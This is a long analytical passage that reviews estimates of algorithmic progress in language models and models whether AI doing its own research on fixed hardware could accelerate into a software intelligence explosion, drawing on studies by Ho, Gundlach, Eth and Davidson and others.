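Newer language models are hard to compare with older ones because tests go out of date. An early model scores zero on a hard mathematics test, and a recent one gets nearly everything right on an easy reading test, so neither test measures how far apart the two models are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links tests through the models that took more than one. If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, their results on B help to place all three tests on the same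 scale.

Researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their equation gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising if its capability is higher and falling if it is lower. They fitted the equation without using release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

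Some of that rise came from bigger training runs. To separate it from algorithmic progress, the researchers used a second equation:

C = k × log(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes by the same recipe, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, and with that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Algorithmic progress was therefore about sixfold a year, because a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, to get the same gain from compute alone.

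The weakest part of this estimate is k, which was about 0.18 for the first Llama generation, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so algorithms must account for more of the same progress. The three values imply annual algorithmic gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times. Including the statistical uncertainty within each generation widens the range to between 1 and 50 times. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to leave it out.

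The paper reports the results of all the alternative methods tried. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 2.7 times a year. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, gave 9 times. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20 times. The old fixed-target method gave 2 to 400 times depending on the target, with a median of about 10.

One pair of models shows why that last method can fail so badly. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, probably because xAI had used its compute less efficiently. Treating the difference as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a fivefold gain per month, or a gain of more than 200 million times per year.

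### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing catch-up progress with frontier progress. Once a leading company has built a model with some ability, others may soon match that ability far more cheaply, because they know it's possible, may know roughly how to do it, and can train on text that the first model wrote. This is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models' abilities that comes from better algorithms.

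Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, measured only catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. He took a dozen levels on an index of ten common tests and tracked the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each one. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction per year. A weighted average was closer to 60-fold, but one level with a rate of about 30,000-fold pulled it up.

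Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. He first blamed two inefficient models, but withdrew that claim after Scher removed them and got the same median. Shah still thought the figure was too high, because newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the tests. But he agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up, and he forecast that the compute needed to reach one level of the index would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher also thought this quite likely.

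*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows that estimates from a single dataset can differ widely. It analyses 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates the efficiency improvement shared by all developers, while allowing each major developer its own level of efficiency. The shared improvement was 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4 times a year.

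They also tracked the least compute needed to reach a low fixed score. Over roughly two years, it fell 50-fold among the ten major developers, or about 7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year.

The fixed-score figures are higher because each record combines shared progress with the skill of a particular company and the peculiarities of a particular model. Even after accounting for the developer and the release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times more from their compute than models near the bottom. With that much variation, the record can fall just because more people are releasing models. A very small model that does well on one test may also be specialized for that kind of task.

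Frontier progress is the better measure for comparing AI with human researchers, because an AI that had just built the best model in the world would have no better model to copy. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how quickly rivals could follow it.

### The rates on one scale

A doubling time of T months is an annual gain of 2^(12/T)-fold. A 16-month doubling time is therefore an annual gain of about 1.7-fold, an 8-month doubling time is about 2.8-fold, and a sixfold annual gain means doubling every 4.6 months.

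| Source | What improved | Period | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherry and Thompson | Median textbook algorithm, a million items | 1940–2019 | 5 years | 1.15 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, AlexNet level | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, fitted equation | From 2012 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation | 2014–2017 | 6 months | 4 times |
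| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, pretraining | 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, shared progress | 2023–2024 | 7 months | 3.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, many tests | To 2025 | 4.6 months | 6 times |
| Scher | Language models, catch-up (median) | 2023–2025 | 3 months | 16 times |

Each study in the table reports faster progress than the one before. Some of that speedup may be real, but the studies also measure different things. The later ones include part of the gain from post-training, and Scher's figure is for catch-up progress.

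The studies give only weak evidence that progress has sped up. In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several different years. Progress was faster after each one, but apart from 2017 the difference was usually slight, and they saw no strong evidence of a drastic change. The 2025 study found that the capability of the best models began rising almost twice as fast in about April 2024, a few months before reasoning models appeared. But that measure includes the effect of extra compute. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

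### Shared weaknesses in the estimates

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that nearly agree, with halving times of 8, 7½ and 6 months. The first is Ho and colleagues' figure for the compute needed in pretraining. The second comes from the price of using a finished model, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements of the same quantity would be. The price-based estimate is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it as an improvement of 3.22 times a year on a test of graduate-level science, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

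Methods that use training compute require knowing how much each model used, which companies often don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues single out the figures for models since 2024 as uncertain, and those figures matter most for a recent baseline.

The fitted equations also have problems. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is untrue. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He also reported that recalculating with updated data left the paper's central estimate at about threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times. The equations also usually ignore differences of scale, although *On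 the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found much larger savings in bigger training runs.

### What efficiency leaves out

Measuring progress by the fall in compute needed for a given ability gives no credit to the method that first makes the ability possible, because there is no earlier compute figure to compare it with. Only later reductions count. Hernandez and Brown thought the progress this leaves out was probably larger than all the progress they measured. AlexNet was a major algorithmic advance, but in their figures it is only the starting point. They suggested that matching AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, by scaling up an early game-playing program could have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used, or even more, though nobody would ever run that experiment.

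Scaling laws can partly fill the gap by estimating how an old method would have performed with far more compute. The estimate is only as reliable as the extrapolation, and for some abilities the compute an old method would need might be so large that the figure has little meaning.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also omit post-training. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold a helpful conversation and giving it a convenient interface. Many more people could use the result, but no standard measure of training efficiency captures the improvement. They also cite an analysis in which single improvements after pretraining, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, often gave as much benefit in a particular area as five times more training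 compute. Ho's review for Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Nobody can turn these gains into a reliable annual rate, because too few companies publish how much compute they use in post-training.

Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because they use more compute to answer each question. A developer might train a model with less compute and make up for it by having the model reason for longer. Measured by training compute alone, this looks like pure progress, even if the total compute needed to get an answer has hardly changed.

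These omissions mostly make the estimates too low, but the estimates could be too high if developers train their models for the tests on which they expect to report scores. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on tests that leading companies had publicised with results on tests that they hadn't. Models did better on the publicised tests by less than three months' worth of normal progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that gaming particular tests isn't the main reason measured progress has been fast. The comparison can't rule out that models have improved more on everything people test than on work that is hard to test, such as choosing a good research question.

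### Choosing a human baseline

Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold a year, midway between two other estimates. They thought the eight-month estimate for training language models was too cautious because it leaves out post-training. A figure of about four months, based on the falling price of using models, seemed too generous to them because cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins also lowered the price.

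In his review for Epoch AI, Ho gives a higher best guess of about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He adds that his answer might change from day to day. As a check, he compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from five years earlier. The newer model does far better on a standard test of knowledge with the same training compute, which suggests two- to fivefold progress a year.

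Humans seem to have improved machine learning algorithms by a factor of about three to ten a year. The lower end of that range is better supported for pretraining, and the upper end is more plausible if post-training is included. Humans achieved this pace with a fast-growing research workforce and increasing compute, so a fixed team on fixed hardware would have made slower progress.

Whether AI would improve algorithms faster than humans have can depend on which estimate in that range is used. A laboratory run by AI that doubled algorithmic efficiency every four months would be working twice as fast as human researchers if their doubling time was eight months. It would be slightly slower than them if Ho's guess of a tenfold gain per year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, is right.

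## How much of that progress depended on bigger computers and better data

Each year, human researchers made algorithms several times more efficient while companies made their training runs several times larger. The usual estimates treat these as separate contributions. But if some of the efficiency gains appeared only because training runs grew, an AI improving itself on fixed hardware couldn't repeat them, and the human pace it has to beat would be slower than the published rates suggest. Better data raises a similar problem, because an AI could produce some kinds of data itself but would have to collect others from the world.

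### One invention, years of progress

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the term "compute-equivalent gain" for how many times more compute an old method would need to perform as well as a new one. Some improvements have the same gain in training runs of every size. Others are scale-dependent, meaning their gain grows with the amount of compute, so they may save almost no compute in a small test but a great deal in a company's largest model.

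Suppose somebody invents a new architecture in 2018. In that year's largest training runs it needs half as much compute as the old one, and its advantage doubles whenever training runs become ten times larger. Nobody invents anything else for six years, but companies make their training runs ten times larger every two years.

| Year | Training compute | Compute the old architecture would need | Gain |
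|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 2020 | 10 | 40 | 4 times |
| 2022 | 100 | 800 | 8 times |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16 times |

A researcher who compared each new model with the old architecture would report that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every two years, even though the only discovery came in 2018 and the later gains came from using it in bigger training runs. If training runs had stayed at their 2018 size, efficiency would have doubled once and then stopped improving.

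An advantage can grow like this if loss falls faster with compute for the new architecture than for the old one. If C is training compute, the avoidable part of the loss is roughly a / C^α for the old architecture and b / C^β for the new one. Both are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If α and β are equal, the lines are parallel and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute, in proportion to C^(β/α − 1). For the doubling in the table, β only has to be 30% larger than α.

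The measured rate also depends on the starting point. A second researcher who compared the 2024 model with the 2018 architecture would find no algorithmic progress, and both would be right. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a more realistic example with mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each piece of text. As training runs grow, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about double that of ordinary transformers.

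### Taking a modern language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tested the estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They looked for the improvements responsible by replacing parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. These parts included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the method for tracking word order. For each version, they measured how much compute it took to reach the same loss.

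Each of these changes made training less than twice as efficient. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they made it 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested, which were mixture-of-experts designs, better data, and better ways of splitting text into pieces. That brought the total to about 76 times, which was still 290 times too small.

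The next experiment tested whether the missing gains would appear in larger models. It compared a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four parts replaced by older ones, and an LSTM, each at a range of sizes. All the models were tiny by current standards. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million.

The lines for the two transformers were almost parallel, so the improvements since 2017 seem to have helped about equally at every size. The LSTM's line was less steep, and it needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak transformer but 29 times as much to match a better one. Extending the lines to the largest runs of 2017 gave a gain of about 77 times, close to earlier estimates. Extending them to typical leading models of 2023, which used about 10^22 operations, gave a gain of 352 times for the switch from LSTMs to early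 transformers.

The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more training text. A 2020 paper led by Kaplan had recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the network. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the network and the text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that developers had followed the first rule and then the second, but for many models nobody knows whether that is true.

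| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Both help more in bigger training runs. For someone who had trained only small models, using about 10^16 operations, algorithms might have improved just 20-fold over the decade, while Moore's Law would have improved the hardware 32-fold.

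These figures suggest that an AI on fixed hardware would gain much less from repeating the improvements humans made than the headline rates imply. Counting only the improvements in the third row would cut the human pace to about 9% a year, which is too low because the switch to transformers already gave a gain of about 77 times at the scale of 2017. A laboratory whose hardware had stopped growing that year would still have got a large part of the benefit. An AI working today would also start with far more compute than anybody had in 2017, and if it found another invention like the transformer, it could use it at its larger scale immediately. The human record contains very few inventions like that, so it is hard to say how often an AI would find one.

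### A long way to extend a line

The weakest part of this work is the extrapolation. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations. Applying the result to 2023 extends the line to training runs more than 100,000 times larger, where a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by up to 25% and found that the same two innovations still accounted for most of the total, but the exact figure of 352 is much less certain than that finding.

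The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because their settings were less well tuned. The field spent years finding good settings for large transformers, and nobody made the same effort for large LSTMs. Researchers long believed that an older optimizer was inherently worse for transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings might similarly make the LSTM's line steeper.

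*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that some advances help small language models, while others help only as compute increases. Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence conclusively rules out the usual assumption that a better algorithm multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. They also describe an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, an AI on fixed hardware could discover much better algorithms and gain almost nothing until somebody built more chips.

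That seems too pessimistic about the last few years. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critique of the MIT study, argued that newer open models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, had made much larger gains, though it accepted that some of these came from data or from copying other models. A reply on behalf of the study agreed that reinforcement learning, a newer optimizer called Muon and DeepSeek's new form of attention were important, but pointed out that the study stopped in 2023. So the study could be right about the LSTM years but a poor guide to what researchers have found since.

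### Comparing models a few months apart

Even if most improvements are scale-dependent, they might not distort every measurement of progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that they make such an explosion less likely but argues that the effect is probably small. He thinks that AI companies compare each new model with their own recent algorithms, and that training compute doesn't grow much between comparisons.

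He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, and another in 2026 with new algorithms and three times as much compute. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. To measure the gain on fixed hardware, the company would also have to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times. The correction lengthens the efficiency doubling time from about seven months to nine.

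Frequent comparisons would also solve most of the problem in the earlier table. A company that compared its 2020 model with its 2018 architecture would see that nothing had changed and wouldn't count the same invention twice.

This is a good answer to the strongest version of the worry, but it depends on Davidson's guess about how companies measure progress. The published estimates usually ignore scale, and mostly use public data covering several years. No company has published the two calculations in the example, so the size of the correction is unknown. Publishing them would settle much of the question, and Davidson asks companies to do so.

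Ho is more worried than Davidson. He thinks software has improved faster than many forecasts assumed, which makes an explosion more likely, but that some of the improvement came from training runs getting larger, which makes it less likely. Overall, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though he doesn't think a shortage of training compute rules it out.

### The case for better data

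Ho also noticed that the algorithms don't seem to have changed enough to explain the high rates of progress. DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, V3 should have been about a million times more efficient. V3 had a mixture-of-experts design and newer forms of attention, but otherwise the two models look fairly similar, so he suspects that data accounts for most of the gains.

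The best argument Ho knows that much of this progress came from better data is Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train models on lightly processed web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and add synthetic text, which other models write to teach particular skills. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

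Millidge thought that algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025 than they had between 2022 and 2024, when companies mostly made models and datasets bigger. He gave the success of reinforcement learning as one example, but thought it was partly due to data. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one, and better pretraining had produced models that could already solve some of the practice problems.

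An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports him. It separated improvements in the model from improvements in the training text between 2019 and 2025. The model changes were those between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a more recent open model, and included the optimizer and many other parts. The older data was about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer data was a much larger collection, selected from across the internet by a program trained to predict which text would help a model most. The data made the bigger difference, although Patel and Han call it "naive" to conclude from this that the work on models mattered much less.

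This is broadly consistent with the MIT study. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, which accounts for most of the MIT total. Both studies found that changes to the model itself brought modest gains after that switch. They may disagree more about the data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, though the team behind one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Better data could explain part of the missing progress, but nobody has shown that it explains a factor of a million.

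### What an AI could do about data by itself

Better data is promising for an AI on fixed hardware because much of the work of improving data is software. An AI could write and test better filters, look for mistakes in existing text, and generate new examples. In mathematics and programming, it could also create practice problems whose answers a computer can check. Ho says that building better practice tasks might even be enough for an intelligence explosion.

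Distillation, one of the most impressive techniques, would help less than it appears to. Developers use it to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation, like other ways of catching up, needs a better model to copy. A laboratory could use it to get existing abilities from smaller models, and so run more copies of an AI researcher, but it would still need another way to improve the best one.

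Some data would also be slow to collect. An AI can check a proof on a computer, but it can't learn just by thinking how a factory repair or a business negotiation turned out. People worry that AI would need millions of records of every kind of work, and that collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other possible shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. The shortage may be less serious for an AI that is trying only to improve its own algorithms, because most of its work happens on computers and leaves a record.

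Producing data also takes compute. Every synthetic example a model writes and every practice problem it attempts uses chip time that could have gone to training a model or testing an idea. On fixed hardware, an AI could choose how to divide the chips among these uses, but giving more to one would leave less for the others.

### Frontier models on less compute than expected

The best evidence that recent progress didn't need ever larger training runs comes from Anthropic. In a December 2026 article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which laws in California and New York begin to treat a model as a frontier model. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of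 the article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any single run.

By contrast, in the decade or so to 2023, compute grew by a factor of about ten million, hundreds of times more than algorithmic efficiency, according to the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. If algorithmic efficiency has since grown faster than compute, an AI that had to keep its training runs at their present size might still have plenty of room to improve.

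Other figures in the article show how much progress can happen after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored about 15 points higher. These gains didn't require a better pretrained model, but they may have required more compute for reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain would have been possible on fixed hardware.

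The statement about training compute also leaves some questions open. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had confirmed that its totals include post-training, so the company wasn't leaving out reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" of the models could exclude the largest ones. And 10^26 operations is thousands of times more compute than the MIT study's typical leading model of 2023 used, so scale-dependent improvements could have contributed a lot to these models.

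More importantly, the totals don't include the research that made such efficient training possible. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's recent progress may have depended on a growing supply of research compute, as *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues. Anthropic's record is therefore good evidence that a company can keep improving its models without making each training run much bigger, but weaker evidence about an AI on fixed hardware, which would have to discover the improvements without extra compute for research.

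## Whether AI researchers could outpace diminishing returns

Like Anthropic, other AI companies need more and more research to keep up their pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Human researchers kept algorithms improving fairly steadily, but only by adding people and machines. An AI that took over the work would face the same growing difficulty, but unlike human researchers, it could run more copies of itself on the same chips each time it became more efficient. Whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on which effect was stronger.

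Economists have found that progress is getting harder almost everywhere they have looked. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues report that doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen sharply in many other industries, products and firms. Clancy reviewed the later debate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found that economists largely agree about the data. Constant research effort doesn't produce constant progress, as economists usually measure it.

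The chip figures are more encouraging for self-improvement than they look. Density doubled every two years for four decades, or 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with almost five doublings of density. If every doubling of density had itself doubled the number of researchers, effort would have grown far faster than the rising difficulty required, and progress in chips would have accelerated. Yudkowsky expected roughly this of minds running on chips they had designed, though the calculation ignores the years it takes to build a chip factory.

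### The equation economists use

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of growth in whole economies. Applied to software, it is:

Speed of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency and L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.6, it raises the speed only about 1.5 times. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always raises efficiency by the same percentage. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time efficiency quadruples.

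A team of fixed size would therefore slow down, and with β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take about 41% longer than the last. To keep up a steady percentage rate, a field must add researchers fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so L^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio, λ/β, is called the returns ratio, r. For chips, r is about five by the rough calculation above.

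Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. If doubling software efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

Speed of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A is the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. If p is exactly 1, the speed of improvement is proportional to efficiency, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and if p is below 1, it keeps falling. Since p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. (Ord writes r for the exponent called p here. Both have their threshold at 1, so they are easy to mix up.)

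Neither δ nor C appears in p. If λ were 0.6, doubling the number of chips once would make research about 1.5 times as fast at every level of efficiency, but it wouldn't turn a slowdown into an acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction between speed and acceleration with a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A laboratory could make very rapid progress with a number below 1, and it could also cross the threshold before anybody noticed an acceleration.

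### Two laboratories that start at the same speed

Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose two AI laboratories each need one month for their first doubling and lose the same amount to duplicated work, with λ at 0.6. In the first, β is 0.5, so r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. In the second, new ideas become harder to find more quickly, with β at 0.75, so r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long.

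| Doubling | Time with r = 1.2 | Time with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2nd | 0.93 months | 1.11 months |
| 5th | 0.76 months | 1.52 months |
| 10th | 0.54 months | 2.55 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 months | 16.7 months |

Both laboratories' progress would look extraordinary at first. After ten doublings, the first laboratory's software would be about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and the laboratory would be working almost five times as fast as the second. If its doubling time kept shrinking at this rate, the result would be a finite-time singularity.

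The second laboratory slows down from the start, but it would still outpace humans for years. It would improve efficiency about 270-fold in its first year, 20-fold in its second, 8-fold in its third and 5-fold in its fourth. Human researchers have improved it about three- to tenfold a year. So AI could improve algorithms much faster than people have without setting off an intelligence explosion. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first doubling takes a month. If it took six months, every time in the table would be six times as long.

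The returns ratio, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how sharply it speeds up or slows down. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson calculate that each doubling would take 35% longer than the last if r were 0.7. They leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, each doubling would take only about 20% longer than the last. Duplication makes both slowdowns and accelerations gentler because researchers whose work overlaps contribute less.

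### Estimates of the returns ratio

Since r is the same ratio whoever does the research, people have tried to estimate it from the human record. They compare how fast software efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the statistical methods for doing this and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises their software estimates and points out that frequent measurements over a long period, which such methods need, are rare in software research. Eth and Davidson give these central values from Epoch AI's work:

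| Area of software | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on the estimate for image recognition, which is closest to modern AI. This estimate measures effort by the number of people in the field, and it puts the 5th and 95th percentiles for r at 0.8 and 2.4. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, r has about a five in six chance of being above 1, before allowing for doubts about the data. Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that suggested an equal or higher value for language models.

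Eth and Davidson also give a much cruder estimate for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson found that the median textbook algorithm improved by 28% a year on very large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year, which would make r about 4. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt", and it probably deserves even less weight than that. Most programmers don't try to invent better algorithms for sorting lists or multiplying matrices, so growth in their number is a poor measure of the effort that went into those problems.

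Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upward twice to apply them to modern AI. Counting post-training and faster ways of running models might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting new abilities might plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

They then reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 for research on fixed hardware, partly because experiments need compute. They also suspect that hardware growth kept making new ideas easy to find, since each time computers got bigger, researchers could look for methods that worked only at the new size. On fixed hardware, those new ideas would stop appearing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this might matter less than it seems. Researchers may have found methods that suit big training runs because they expected training runs to get bigger. An AI that knew its hardware was fixed would have good reason to look for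 methods that made better use of smaller runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Eth and Davidson's final range is centred, on a logarithmic scale, on 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown. They reached that range by making adjustments based on judgement, and these are large enough to change the result from one to the other. So although Eth and Davidson consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", the historical estimates do little to settle whether one would happen.

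Even a high r would eventually fall to zero, because fixed hardware must have some best possible software, and AI would approach that limit. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first AI able to do all of its own research would be close to it. Developers would probably have trained that AI with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs on the way to adulthood, so there should be plenty of room to learn more efficiently. If r started above 1, progress could accelerate until r fell below 1 and then slow down.

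### Why researcher counts are a poor guide

Counting the people or papers in a field is a weak way to measure research effort. If newcomers to a growing field are less productive than existing researchers, effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If newcomers have better tools and training, the true r is lower than the estimate.

Ideas also cross between fields. Transformers for language depend on residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network and became popular through work on image recognition. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed residual connections, but adding everyone who works on images would include a lot of research that never helped language models. Counts of staff at AI companies have the same problem, since those companies also use ideas from universities. If the outside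 effort grew more slowly than the companies did, estimates of r based only on the companies' staff will be too low.

Measuring research effort by the number of researchers also attributes to them progress that came from bigger computers, which makes r look too high for an AI with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this problem by combining researchers, experiment compute and the compute used by AI research assistants into one measure of effort. They weight the growth of each by its share of research spending, assuming that a sensible company spends more on whatever helps it most. Nobody outside the companies knows these shares, but researchers and experiment compute both grew about threefold a year, so total effort also grew about threefold whatever their shares, provided AI assistants were still a small part of it. They put efficiency growth at threefold a year too, which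 makes r equal to 1.

That estimate is only as reliable as its figure for efficiency growth. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho has guessed, the same calculation gives an r of about 2.1. Recent figures for research effort are no more certain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Most of these estimates also assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate. Constant growth is enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values, so these estimates don't show how sharp an acceleration would be.

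### How many researchers can work at once

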